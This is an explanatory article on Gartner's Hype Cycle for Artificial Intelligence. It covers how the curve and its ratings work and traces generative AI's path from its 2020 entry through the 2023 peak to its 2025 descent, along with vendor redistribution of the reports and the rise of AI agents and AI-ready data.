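# Generative AI on Gartner's Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence

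## How the Hype Cycle works, and the AI editions before ChatGPT

The Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence is a report that Gartner, a US research and advisory firm, has published every summer since 2017. Its main chart places some 25 to 35 AI technologies along a curve that climbs steeply, falls, and then rises gently to a level stretch. A technology's position shows how far Gartner thinks expectations have run ahead of real use. Gartner added generative AI, which learns from existing examples to produce new text, images, code or other content, in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public, more than two years later, in November 2022.

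The AI edition is one of more than 130 Hype Cycles that Gartner publishes each year for different subjects and industries. The best known is the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, which covers new technologies of every kind. People often confuse it with the AI edition, but the two can put the same technology in different places.

Executives in companies and governments buy Gartner's research, mostly by subscription, to help them decide which technologies to adopt and when. In its annual report for 2024, Gartner reported about 14,000 client enterprises and more than 505,000 direct client interactions, and called research its largest and most profitable segment. The whole company took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to Daily Research News' *Gartner Momentum Slows*. Gartner reserves its Hype Cycle research for paying clients. Everyone else gets press releases, short articles on Gartner's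 website and the copies that technology vendors pass on, as Intel did with the 2022 AI edition. Most people therefore know the chart but not the written profiles that accompany it, which fill most of the 109 pages of the 2023 edition.

### The curve and its phases

Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn came up with the Hype Cycle in 1995. According to her colleague Mark Raskino in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Fenn had noticed that new technologies attracted a burst of interest and press coverage, dropped from view, and began to reappear a year or two later. He attributes the names of the phases to her reading *The Lord of the Rings* at the time.

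Raskino describes the curve as a blend of social excitement and adoption. The excitement rises and fades, which produces the hump on the left of the chart. Adoption begins with a long tail of early users, speeds up and levels off, which produces the slow rise on the right. Because the curve combines the two, it is not obvious what the vertical axis measures. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), the firm's own guide to the method, called it "visibility" and plotted it against "maturity". Gartner later changed the axes to expectations and time. Raskino said visibility is only a symptom of what people believe a technology will be worth.

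Linden and Fenn explain that each technology also has its own vertical scale, so a niche networking method at the top of its curve may still attract less attention than a famous technology lower down.

Gartner divides the curve into five phases. The definitions here come from the back of *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023).

- **Innovation Trigger.** A breakthrough, public demonstration or product launch sets off strong interest in the press and the industry.
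- **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Technology leaders push the innovation to its limits in well-publicised projects, with "some successes, but more failures". Only conference organisers and publishers make money.
- **Trough of Disillusionment.** The innovation does not live up to the inflated expectations and quickly goes out of fashion. The press loses interest, "except for a few cautionary tales".
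- **Slope of Enlightenment.** A widening range of organisations learns through experiment where the innovation helps and what its risks are. Vendors bring out off-the-shelf tools.
- **Plateau of Productivity.** The benefits are proven and accepted, and adoption enters its rapid growth phase. About 20% of the target audience has adopted the technology, or is adopting it, as the phase begins.

The trough describes opinion of a technology, which can still gain users during that phase. Linden and Fenn note that trials continue in the trough and that vendors use early feedback to improve their products. The plateau marks the start of mass adoption, not its completion. Gartner has lowered the threshold for reaching it by about a third since 2003, when Linden and Fenn put it at about 30% of the target audience.

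The shape or colour of each marker on the chart shows the "years to mainstream adoption", Gartner's forecast of how long the technology will take to reach the plateau. The bands are less than two years, two to five, five to ten, and more than ten. Linden and Fenn wrote that a technology normally took five to eight years to complete the cycle. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging, which skipped the peak and the trough, took two to four years, and "long-fuse" technologies could take one or two decades. Linden and Fenn classed artificial intelligence as long-fuse and also called it a "phoenix", a technology that goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment again and again.

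Raskino estimated that only about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau. The 2003 guide told readers to expect most technologies to pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, a claim outside researchers have since tested, but it did not say that they would recover.

### Reading a profile: computer vision in 2023

Each point on the chart has a profile a few pages long, in which Gartner's analysts define the technology, rate it, list what is driving adoption and holding it back, advise users, and name sample vendors. The computer vision profile in the 2023 edition shows how the ratings fit together.

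| Rating | Gartner's scale | Computer vision, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Low, moderate, high, transformational | Transformational |
| Market penetration | Share of the target audience, in bands such as under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and 20–50% | 20–50% |
| Maturity | Embryonic, emerging, adolescent, early mainstream, mature mainstream, legacy, obsolete | Early mainstream |
| Years to mainstream adoption | Under 2, 2–5, 5–10, over 10 | Under 2 |

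"Transformational" means that a technology allows new ways of doing business across industries, causing major shifts in how those industries work. A "high" benefit, one level lower, means that a technology allows new ways of running particular processes, with significantly more revenue or lower costs for a single enterprise. "Early mainstream" describes a proven technology in its third generation of products, whose vendors and uses are still changing fast. An "emerging" technology is one vendors have only begun to sell, at high prices and with much customisation, while industry leaders run pilots.

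In the computer vision profile, analysts Nick Ingelbrecht and Shubhangi Vashisth define computer vision as a set of technologies for capturing and analysing real-world images and video to extract meaningful information. The drivers they list include better neural networks, cheaper tools and the spread of cameras, which produce more footage than people can review. The obstacles include expensive high-end systems, a shortage of independent benchmarks, poor integration with existing software, and patents. The eight sample vendors include Amazon Web Services, Baidu, Google and Microsoft Azure.

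The chart placed computer vision on the Slope of Enlightenment. The report profiles technologies in their order along the curve, and computer vision comes last, so no other AI technology in the edition was closer to the plateau. Gartner also sorts the technologies into a priority matrix, a table with benefit ratings down the side and years to mainstream adoption across the top. Computer vision was the only technology in the top left cell, which combines the highest benefit rating with the shortest time to adoption. Gartner used only the top two of the four benefit ratings that year, rating 12 of the 29 technologies in the matrix transformational and 17 high.

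Gartner's ratings are not fully consistent, so a reader cannot work out a technology's position from its penetration, or its years left to the plateau from its position. If at least 20% of the target audience already used computer vision, it should have been at the plateau by Gartner's threshold, not up to two years away. Cloud AI services (ready-made AI tools that developers rent over the internet) had the same penetration and maturity ratings, yet Gartner expected them to need another two to five years. Edge AI, which runs on local devices instead of in data centres, was only entering the trough in 2023, but Gartner put it less than two years from the plateau. One possible explanation is that Gartner treats the 20% figure as a rough guide, alongside other signs of the plateau such as stable tools and accepted benefits.

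### How Gartner decides a position

Linden and Fenn describe a technology's placement on the curve as "a consensus assessment of hype and maturity" by Gartner's analysts. Hype counts for more early on, when little is known about the technology's performance, while evidence of maturity and adoption counts for more later. Raskino lists stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from Gartner's clients among the inputs. The enquiries give Gartner information that few outsiders have, but they also mean that its customers' worries influence where technologies are placed.

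Analysts judge a technology within a particular market, so it can occupy quite different positions on different Hype Cycles. Linden and Fenn give the example of speech recognition, which in 2003 could be on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

Neither account gives the weight of each input or explains how the analysts measure hype or settle disagreements. Gartner's public explanation of the Hype Cycle describes the phases and their uses, but not how Gartner decides where to place a technology. KDnuggets' *More than the Hype* (2017) called the method "a closely guarded secret", a slight exaggeration given what Linden and Fenn had published, but an outsider still could not reproduce a placement. The notice at the end of Gartner's 2023 report describes the contents, placements included, as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

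Gartner's past placement of chatbots suggests how much room for judgement its analysts have. Linden and Fenn expected fewer than 5% of potential users to have adopted a technology when it starts up the slope. Software Strategies Blog's *What’s New In Gartner’s Hype Cycle For AI, 2020* (2020) reported that Gartner put the penetration of chatbots at 20% to 50% that year. Yet chatbots were still in the trough a year later, according to Combs (2021), who covered the new edition for the news site TechRepublic.

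### From Smart Machines to generative AI

The Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence grew out of an earlier one for Smart Machines. Gartner (2014) listed Smart Machines among its new Hype Cycles for 2014, a year in which it assessed more than 2,000 technologies in 119 areas. Further editions followed in July 2015 and July 2016. On 24 July 2017, Gartner replaced it with the first Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence.

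Client demand was probably a major reason for the new name. Six days before that first edition, Gartner (2017) announced that "artificial intelligence" had risen to seventh place among search terms on its website by May 2017, from outside the top 100 in January 2016. Excitement also showed in the Emerging Technologies edition of the same summer. Datanami (2017) reported that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, debuted there right at the peak, next to machine learning.

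Generative AI entered the AI edition on 27 July 2020. *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020* (Goasduff, 2020) lists it as one of five newcomers among 30 technologies, along with small data, composite AI, responsible AI and "things as customers", meaning machines that buy goods or services. Gartner defined generative AI that year as machine learning methods that learn from data how artefacts are made up, then generate new, realistic ones that resemble the originals without repeating them. Thirteen of the previous year's entries were removed, merged or moved to other charts, so a technology can leave the AI edition without having reached the plateau or failed.

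The 2020 edition also assessed AI as a whole. Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular said that AI as a general concept would be "rolling off" the peak, by which she meant that it was starting to deliver on its potential. Gartner defines the stage after the peak as one of disappointment, so her description better fits the later Slope of Enlightenment.

Generative AI was at the Innovation Trigger in the edition of 29 July 2021, and presumably in 2020 too, since technologies normally move along the curve from left to right. Combs reports that it was rated as emerging, in use by less than 1% of its target audience, and two to five years from the plateau. Of the six technologies she lists at the Innovation Trigger with that forecast, generative AI had the lowest penetration. Composite AI, which combines different AI techniques in one system, had already reached 5% to 20%.

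Gartner nonetheless told clients to watch generative AI because it expected rapid adoption. Its analysts predicted disruption in software development, where generative AI together with other automation could take over up to 70% of programmers' work, and warned of fraud, disinformation and deepfakes. Much of their attention went to science and industry. Goasduff (2021), in *The 4 Trends That Prevail on the Gartner Hype Cycle for AI*, cited a drug for obsessive compulsive disorder that generative AI had helped to create in under a year. The article also gave Gartner's estimate that by 2025 more than 30% of new drugs and materials would be systematically discovered using such techniques.

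The last edition before ChatGPT came out on 8 July 2022. According to the text reproduced in Biggerplate's *What’s New in A.I. (Artificial Intelligence) from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (2023), companies had reached a stage of "everyday AI", and the most crowded part of the curve was towards the peak. Gartner's own summary, *What’s New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022), sorted the technologies into four groups centred on data, models, applications and people. It placed generative AI under "model-centric AI", with foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), deep learning and three others. The summary's text does not give generative AI's position on the curve, but it was at the Innovation Trigger in 2021 and at the peak in July 2023, so in 2022 it was most likely between the two.

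Afraz Jaffri, who co-wrote the report, advised clients to pay particular attention to composite AI, edge AI and decision intelligence, a discipline for modelling how an organisation makes decisions and improving them through feedback. Wiles's article, published on 15 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT's release, explains all three at some length and mentions generative AI once, in a list. Gartner had put generative AI on the chart early and in 2021 had singled it out for rapid adoption, but clients who followed the 2022 summary would have focused on other technologies.

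## 2023: generative AI at the peak

Generative AI, which Gartner's 2022 summary had mentioned only once, dominated the AI edition of 19 July 2023. Jaffri wrote that it had made an impact "like no other technology in the past decade" and placed it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, together with foundation models. He complained that the hype, often in the news media, generally focused on "cherry-picked examples of output" instead of a realistic assessment of the models' strengths and weaknesses. A large gap remained between the impact people expected and their use of the technology.

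On 3 October, Gartner (2023) reported that 10% of the more than 1,400 executives in a new poll had generative AI in production and 45% were piloting it, up from 4% and 15% in a poll of executives in March and April. Eight days later, Gartner (2023) put the share of enterprises that had used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them at less than 5% for 2023, which fits the spring poll better than the later one.

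Jaffri nonetheless advised clients to move early and give particular attention to generative AI and decision intelligence, saying early adopters would gain a significant competitive advantage. Gartner expected generative AI to reach the plateau in two to five years, the same forecast as in 2021.

### Two profiles that do not fit together

Svetlana Sicular and Brian Burke wrote the generative AI profile. They expected most technology products and services to include generative AI within 12 months. They thought invented answers, factual errors, bias and users' inexperience ruled it out for critical uses, and warned that some vendors would use the term "generative AI" to sell inferior products. They cut Gartner's estimate of how much of programmers' work could be automated from up to 70% in 2021 to up to 30%, and did not explain why.

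Arun Chandrasekaran wrote the profile of foundation models, which Gartner placed next to generative AI on the curve.

| | Generative AI | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Transformational | Transformational |
| Maturity | Adolescent | Adolescent |
| Market penetration | 1–5% | 5–20% |
| Years to mainstream adoption | 2–5 | 5–10 |

"Adolescent" means that a technology is in its second generation of products and has spread beyond early adopters. That is a generous description of something that at most 5% of its intended users had adopted. The last two rows are odder, because Gartner expected foundation models to reach the plateau later than generative AI even though they had higher penetration. At the top of their band, foundation models would already have been at the 20% that marks the start of the plateau.

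The forecasts also seem inconsistent with how the technology works. Sicular and Burke noted that ChatGPT relies on foundation models, so a company that adopts it also adopts a foundation model. The products therefore seem unlikely to become mainstream years before the models they run on.

One possible explanation is that the two profiles were written for different audiences. A separate forecast for foundation models makes sense if that profile is for organisations that build on them directly, and several of the obstacles Chandrasekaran lists, such as the cost of training and the need for specialist skills, apply to such organisations. But in an interview with VentureBeat that August, Chandrasekaran said that generative AI includes foundation models. If so, generative AI could not have had lower penetration than foundation models among the same audience. More likely, different analysts rated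 the two technologies separately and nobody reconciled the results. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) moved foundation models into the two-to-five-year band, alongside generative AI.

### Gartner's two lists

Gartner sorted most of the other technologies in the edition into two lists by their relation to generative AI (Perri, 2023, *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle*).

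- **Innovations that generative AI would fuel (14):** artificial general intelligence (a still hypothetical machine able to do any intellectual task a person can), AI engineering, autonomic systems (which manage themselves), cloud AI services, composite AI, computer vision, data-centric AI (which concentrates on improving training data), edge AI, intelligent applications, ModelOps (the management of models throughout their working life), operational AI systems, prompt engineering, smart robots and synthetic data.
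- **Innovations that would fuel generative AI (10):** AI simulation, AI trust, risk and security management, causal AI (which works with cause and effect as well as correlation), data labelling, first-principles AI (which builds the laws of physics into models), foundation models, knowledge graphs (machine-readable records of things and how they are related), multiagent systems, neuro-symbolic AI (which combines machine learning with symbolic systems) and responsible AI.

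Besides generative AI itself, only four of the 29 technologies in the priority matrix are on neither list: decision intelligence, neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain), autonomous vehicles, and AI maker and teaching kits. Gartner had therefore organised most of its Hype Cycle for AI around a technology it considered overhyped.

The division between the lists is loose. Gartner put multiagent systems, in which several AI agents work together or alongside each other, among the innovations that would fuel generative AI. But according to their profile in Jaffri, language models equipped with tools and memory were raising interest in multiagent systems, so generative AI was fueling them at least as much as the reverse. Gartner rated them embryonic, with penetration below 1%.

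Perri's article, Gartner's public account of the edition, reported that generative AI was at the peak and had made developers and office workers more productive. It left out the cherry-picked examples and the gap between expectations and use, so readers without access to the full report missed Gartner's main reasons for calling the expectations inflated.

### The other Hype Cycle and the headlines

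Most headlines that summer were about the Emerging Technologies edition, which also had generative AI at the peak. Gartner published it on 2 August, according to GitHub's *Complimentary 2023 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Emerging Technologies Report* (2023). Gartner (2023) announced it on 16 August in a press release with generative AI in the title. Perri's article on the AI edition followed on 17 August, the same day Gartner (2023) announced that generative AI was also at the peak of a third Hype Cycle, for revenue and sales technology.

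The Emerging Technologies edition covers 25 technologies, from post-quantum cryptography to tools for controlling cloud costs, according to *What's New in the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (Perri, 2023). It groups generative AI under the theme "emergent AI". Its forecast for generative AI was again two to five years. The two 2023 editions therefore put generative AI in the same position, but alongside different technologies. The editions differed more in 2022, when the Emerging Technologies edition did not show generative AI, though it had foundation models near the top of the peak, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023).

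Gartner's press release described generative AI as being at the peak and "projected to reach transformational benefit within two to five years", which could suggest a steady climb. Its text did not mention the Trough of Disillusionment. Architecture & Governance's *Gartner Places Generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations* reproduced the release, and iTnews' *Generative AI hits peak of inflated expectations on Gartner Hype Cycle* followed it closely.

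Silicon Republic's *Generative AI hype has hit the ‘peak of inflated expectations’* (2023) also covered the Emerging Technologies edition. It explained that the peak is the second part of the cycle and brings many failures as well as successes, but did not mention that a fall comes next. It described emergent AI as part of generative AI, which reverses Gartner's categories.

BigDATAwire's *GenAI Re-Debuts Atop Gartner’s 2023 Hype Cycle* (2023), about the same edition, predicted that generative AI would fall from the peak: "There is nowhere for it to go but down." It joked that by August 2024 people might need reminding what generative AI had been, although in Gartner's model a technology can recover from the trough. The original headline called the appearance a debut, which the editors corrected a year later because generative AI had been in the 2020 and 2021 Emerging Technologies editions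 before Gartner dropped it in 2022.

Neowin did not name the edition, but it listed the technologies from the Emerging Technologies edition. It warned that expectations "could plummet" as people learned generative AI's limits, and it called the placement subjective, "more of a fuzzy estimate" than a precise one.

TechRepublic was the only one of these outlets to write about the AI edition, and it gave the fullest explanation. In *Generative AI and Foundation Models Face Inflated Expectations*, Crouse (2023) presented the peak as a normal stage and described the trough as a low point before the Slope of Enlightenment. Crouse also pointed readers to TechRepublic's separate article on the Emerging Technologies edition. The article mistakenly attributed the disillusionment with edge AI and knowledge graphs to "Gartner's survey", when Gartner's analysts decide the placements by consensus.

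Chandrasekaran, who co-wrote the Emerging Technologies edition, told VentureBeat that generative AI belonged at the peak, mainly because so many products were said to contain it. He said that clients who saw benefits were seeing nothing close to what vendors claimed. He called the trough inevitable and said that it was "already happening, in some sense", though he had not yet seen customers give up on the technology. He could not say how quickly generative AI would reach the plateau.

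Chris Howard, Gartner's global chief of research, discussed the AI edition in a podcast on 22 August, less than five weeks after it was published. According to the episode description of Gartner's *The AI Hype Cycle 2023* (2023), he suggested that generative AI might already be past the peak and that its early adopters were disillusioned as a result. His remark does not prove the placement wrong, since a technology near the top of the curve could be on either side of it, but it shows how quickly a yearly chart can become outdated when its subject changes fast.

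### How vendors spread the reports

Gartner sells companies the right to share its reports as licensed copies called reprints. ComplexDiscovery noted that a Hype Cycle for legal technology cost $1,995 from Gartner, while vendors with distribution rights typically offered it free. Vendors usually ask for contact details in return. Gartner coordinates the timing so that all licensees have "equal opportunities for lead collection", or gathering possible customers' details.

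In 2023 several companies distributed the AI edition. Snorkel AI offered the full *Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Artificial Intelligence* to anyone who gave an email address. Intel also had a sign-up page for it, and Hyland, which sells document management software, had a complete copy on its website. Hyland now offers a newer report on AI agents, the *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI*.

On 3 August 2023, two weeks before Gartner published Perri's article, eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI is at the Peak* (2023) quoted the AI edition of the Hype Cycle via the vendor Snorkel AI.

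The vendors' introductions were more upbeat than the report. Snorkel AI invited readers to discover technologies "that can deliver high impact today" and did not mention inflated expectations. Intel mentioned hype on its page, but not generative AI, and repeated the 2022 edition's phrase about a stage of "everyday AI". Both companies had a stake in the report because it named them as sample vendors, Snorkel AI under data labelling and Intel under neuromorphic computing.

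Many companies advertise such a listing. Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* allows them to say that Gartner "named" or "recognized" them, but not that it "featured" or "highlighted" them, and they may not imply that inclusion is an award. They must also add a disclaimer that Gartner does not endorse any vendor. Companies can still describe their listings in flattering terms under these rules. For example, Q.ANT, which develops light-based computing, announced that its listings in three Hype Cycles for 2024 highlighted its "pioneering efforts".

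A notice from Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, differed greatly from the Gartner report it advertised. Gartner's 2024 edition listed Pasqal as one of eight sample vendors for quantum AI, which aims to run AI algorithms on quantum computers. Quantum AI was the only technology on the chart with a low benefit rating. Its penetration was below 1%, and Gartner expected it to take more than ten years to reach the plateau. Analysts Chirag Dekate and Soyeb Barot told clients to prioritize AI and generative AI over any investment in quantum AI, which was unlikely to bring material gains within two to three years.

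Pasqal's *2024 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for AI research has been published* opens with the listing but leaves out Gartner's rating, forecast and advice. It quotes Gartner's view that generative AI had passed the peak and that other AI techniques would produce more value in 2024. It then quotes Gartner's definition of quantum AI, which mentions "new and more powerful AI algorithms". A reader could easily conclude that Gartner was recommending quantum AI as one of those other techniques, but Gartner was advising the opposite.

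Pasqal quoted Gartner accurately, added the disclaimer and offered the full report on request. Gartner's rules require vendors to quote word for word, but this does not prevent them from choosing only favourable passages. Pasqal was more forthcoming a year later. Its *2025 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for AI research has been published* includes Gartner's statement that the business impact of quantum AI "today is low", followed by three industries that might benefit. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) published a further warning from Dekate, who said that vendors claiming to offer quantum AI were usually selling something else. Gartner advised buyers to "refuse vendor theater".

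In its answers to questions about independence, Gartner says that influence over its content or coverage "is not, and has never been, for sale", and that analysts ignore whether a vendor is a client when deciding whom to cover. Analysts may not own shares in the companies they cover. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* adds that the vast majority of the firm's revenue comes from users of technology, although vendors also buy its research and exhibition space at its conferences.

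These are Gartner's own assurances, but the quantum AI profile supports them. Amazon, Google and IBM were also among its sample vendors, and Gartner still gave the technology its lowest benefit rating. The weakness is that many non-subscribers receive the Hype Cycle, which is meant to help buyers see through inflated claims, from companies with something to sell. Gartner earns money from those copies, so it gains when vendors find a report worth handing out.

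## 2024 and 2025: generative AI descends while AI agents and AI-ready data rise

Gartner published its next Hype Cycle for AI on 17 June 2024, eleven months after placing generative AI at the peak. In it, Afraz Jaffri and Haritha Khandabattu wrote that generative AI had passed the peak, although hype about it continued. Investment in AI had reached a new high and was going largely into generative AI, which in most cases had not yet delivered the business value companies anticipated. Jaffri and Khandabattu expected more value in 2024 from projects that used other AI techniques, alone or combined with generative AI, because those projects could follow standard processes.

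AI engineering and knowledge graphs moved furthest that year, and both owed much of their rise to generative AI's problems. AI engineering unifies how an organisation handles data, models and software, so that it can run many AI systems reliably instead of a few pilots. According to its Gartner profile, few organisations had the foundations for this, and the hype around generative AI had greatly increased demand for AI engineering. Knowledge graphs offer dependable logic and reasoning that people can follow, whereas the deep learning behind generative AI makes powerful but fallible predictions.

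AI-ready data and multiagent systems were still at the Innovation Trigger. Gartner rated both as embryonic, with penetration of 1–5% for AI-ready data and below 1% for multiagent systems. Composite AI was also in this first phase, which seems inconsistent with Gartner's rating of it as early mainstream, with 20–50% penetration and less than two years to the plateau.

Cloud AI services moved back from the Slope of Enlightenment to the trough. THE Journal put this, rather than generative AI's descent, in the headline of its 2024 article *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'*. Gartner blamed the many new generative services, whose customers had problems with capacity, reliability and fluctuating costs. It also cut its estimate of the technology's penetration from 20–50% to 5–20%, while writing that use "continues to increase". Gartner was probably rating a broader category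 under the old name, since so many organisations are unlikely to have abandoned these services while use was growing.

### Generative AI's profile in 2024

Svetlana Sicular, who wrote the generative AI profile alone this time, kept three of the four ratings from 2023: transformational benefit, adolescent maturity, and two to five years to the plateau. The fourth, Gartner's estimate of market penetration, rose from 1–5% to 20–50%, skipping the band in between and matching the estimate for foundation models.

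At that penetration, generative AI should already have been at the plateau, as should computer vision in 2023. The profile does not explain the jump either. Its one adoption figure comes from a 2023 Gartner survey, in which 18% of leaders highly involved in AI described their organisations as advanced in adopting generative AI. An organisation can use generative AI without being advanced in adopting it, so the survey is consistent with the new estimate but does not establish it.

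Sicular wrote that most organisations were using generative AI internally and for low-risk purposes. The leading uses were advanced chatbots, coding assistance and internal service desks. As in 2023, problems such as invented answers ruled out critical uses "for now". She also warned that licensing and pricing differed between providers and could surprise customers.

Gartner again lowered its estimate of how much of programmers' work could be automated, from up to 30% to 5–10%, while coding assistants spread. Sicular still advised clients to pilot these tools with the aim of introducing them quickly, and to buy generative AI for low-risk uses instead of building it.

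The generative AI profile is the last one under the heading "At the Peak", immediately before "Sliding into the Trough". Gartner arranges profiles in order along the curve, so generative AI was just past the highest point, in the part of the peak phase where the curve had begun to fall. This position is consistent with the report's introduction, even though the heading seems to contradict it.

### Finance at the peak, procurement in the trough

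On 20 August 2024, Gartner put generative AI in finance at the peak. A day later, when it announced that year's Emerging Technologies edition, it said generative AI in general had passed the peak. The two statements are compatible, since finance departments could still have high hopes for generative AI after enthusiasm elsewhere began to fade.

A year later, generative AI was further along the cycle in procurement, the work of choosing suppliers and negotiating contracts. On 30 July 2025, Gartner (2025) announced that generative AI for procurement had entered the trough. It still told procurement departments that early adopters could gain a strategic edge over competitors, and it listed contract management and supplier recommendations among the tasks that generative AI could help automate. Companies could get very different ideas of where generative AI stood, depending on which of these announcements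 they read.

### AI agents and AI-ready data reach the peak

Gartner released the 2025 AI edition in June, according to eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough of Disillusionment* (2025). On 5 August, Gartner (2025) announced that AI agents and AI-ready data were the two fastest-advancing technologies on the chart and had reached the peak. Multimodal AI and AI TRiSM were also at the peak. Multimodal models learn from several kinds of data at once, such as text, images and sound. AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management) consists of technical controls that enforce an organisation's policies on its AI systems.

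Gartner defines AI agents as fully or partly autonomous software that uses AI to perceive its surroundings, make decisions, act and achieve goals. A chatbot might explain how to book a trip, while an agent could compare the flights and make the booking. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *The hype cycle for AI now goes beyond Gen AI* (2025), which closely follows Gartner's own article on the edition, Gartner credited the rise of agents to advances in generative AI, multimodal understanding and composite AI. Organisations could now use agents for complex tasks, but did not really trust them to work without human oversight and worried about the effects of their mistakes. Agents also raised problems with data security and access control.

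Khandabattu described the change as a "gradual pivot" from generative AI towards the foundations that support it, including AI agents and AI-ready data. The description fits AI-ready data better than agents. Many agents run on large language models, so a company that turns from generative AI to agents is often using the same models for more ambitious tasks.

AI-ready data is data that an organisation has shown to be fit for a particular AI use. Gartner says fitness depends on both the use and the AI technique, so no dataset is AI-ready in general. For example, a company that removes unusual transactions to tidy up a sales report may delete the cases that a fraud-detection model needs. In its 2024 profile, Gartner advised organisations to set minimum standards for each use, check the data's origin and quality, and keep testing the data after the system went into service.

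Gartner argues that AI-ready data matters because companies increasingly buy their models instead of building them. Competitors can buy the same models, so a company's own data becomes its main way of getting more out of them. In *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025), Gartner predicted that through 2026 organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects that lacked such data.

The phases and forecasts for 2025 show that a technology can move quickly along the curve without getting closer to widespread use. The forecasts come from Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* (2025), a copy of an article by the technology site ZDNET.

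| Technology | Phase in 2024 | Years to plateau, 2024 | Phase in 2025 | Years to plateau, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Not listed (multiagent systems at Innovation Trigger) | 5–10 for multiagent systems | Peak | 2–5 |
| AI-ready data | Innovation Trigger | 2–5 | Peak | 5–10 |
| Multimodal AI | Not listed | – | Peak | 2–5 |
| AI TRiSM | Peak | 2–5 | Peak | 2–5 |
| Generative AI | Peak, past the top | 2–5 | Trough | 2–5 |

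AI-ready data moved from the first phase to the second because expectations rose, even as Gartner lengthened its forecast of the time it would take to reach the plateau. Gartner attributed the place of both AI-ready data and AI agents at the peak to heightened interest accompanied by "ambitious projections and speculative promises", so the placement was a warning as well as a sign of importance. Khandabattu cautioned that agents would not suit every case and that companies needed to work out where they would help. More than a year later, Gartner (2026) reported that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents.

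Whether AI agents were new to the AI edition in 2025 depends on how Gartner counts new entries. Neither "AI agents" nor "multimodal AI" appears among the 29 technologies in the 2024 priority matrix. Yet Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2025* (2025) lists only three additions for 2025: AI governance platforms, FinOps for AI (the management of AI costs) and AI-native software engineering. The description of AI agents as one of the fastest movers also suggests that they had an earlier position.

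Gartner most likely treated AI agents in 2025 as a new name for its existing entry on multiagent systems. The 2024 profile of multiagent systems already described language models with memory and access to other software as AI agents. In Gartner's undated video *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker uses "multiagent" and "agentic" computing as two names for one trend. The speaker expected the trend to accelerate because companies needed AI products from different suppliers to work together, and cited an announcement that Microsoft's and SAP's assistants could now do so. Multimodal AI has no obvious predecessor, so Spotlight AR's list may not include everything new to the chart.

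AI-native software engineering, which Gartner counted as new, means developing software with methods designed around AI tools. Gartner expected AI to eventually be part of most software engineering tasks, but said engineers still used it mainly for coding and testing, where it assisted them more than it worked independently. Computer vision, the technology closest to the plateau in 2023, left the chart because it had matured.

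### The evidence against generative AI

In its article on the 2025 edition, Gartner said AI leaders were struggling to prove generative AI's value. It reported that organisations had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI initiatives in 2024, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders said their CEOs were happy with the return on AI investment. To support the case for AI-ready data, Gartner reported that 57% of organisations estimated their data was not AI-ready. eDiscovery Today quotes the first two figures directly from Gartner and SecurityWorldMarket repeats all three, but neither names a survey.

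The first two figures may come from a Gartner survey of 432 respondents in the US, the UK, France, Germany, India and Japan, carried out in the fourth quarter of 2024. Gartner (2025) published results from it on 30 June 2025, around the time the new edition came out, but these do not confirm that it was the source. The survey covered adoption of AI and generative AI and compared organisations with high and low AI maturity. It is a plausible source because Gartner makes the same comparison in its article straight after the two figures, reporting that less mature organisations had trouble finding suitable uses while mature ones struggled to find skilled staff.

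The origin of the 57% is less clear. It probably does not come from Gartner's July 2024 survey of 1,203 data management leaders, which found that 63% of organisations either lacked the right data management practices for AI or were unsure whether they had them. That survey covered practices rather than the state of the data, and the 63% includes those who were unsure.

The figures are weaker evidence against generative AI than they appear. The $1.9 million is average spending on generative AI, and a few very large spenders could have pushed it well above what a typical organisation spent. The satisfaction figure covers AI investment as a whole and is based on what AI leaders said about their CEOs, rather than on CEOs' own answers. Without a figure for an earlier year, it is also impossible to tell from this one whether satisfaction had fallen. Poor data causes problems for every kind of AI.

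More encouragingly, 45% of leaders in organisations with high AI maturity said in the 2024 survey that their AI initiatives stayed in production for at least three years, compared with 20% in organisations with low maturity. But ChatGPT was only about two years old then, so the result mostly reflects experience with older kinds of AI.

Other publications changed the figures when they repeated them. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) subtracted the 57% from 100% and reported that only 43% of organisations said their data was ready, which assumes that nobody was unsure. testRigor's *Gartner Hype-Cycle for AI 2025*, a blog post by a software testing company, reported that fewer than 30% of CEOs were happy with their returns, wrongly implying that Gartner had surveyed the CEOs themselves. It also misreported the 57% as companies whose data was "enterprise-grade at best", and placed AI-ready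 data both at the peak and on the Slope of Enlightenment.

### Approaching the trough or already in it

Gartner's press release of 5 August included the chart, but its text mentioned only the pivot from generative AI, not the trough. Gartner's web page on the edition had a similarly mild title, *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* (2025). Other outlets described generative AI's decline more directly but disagreed about how far it had fallen.

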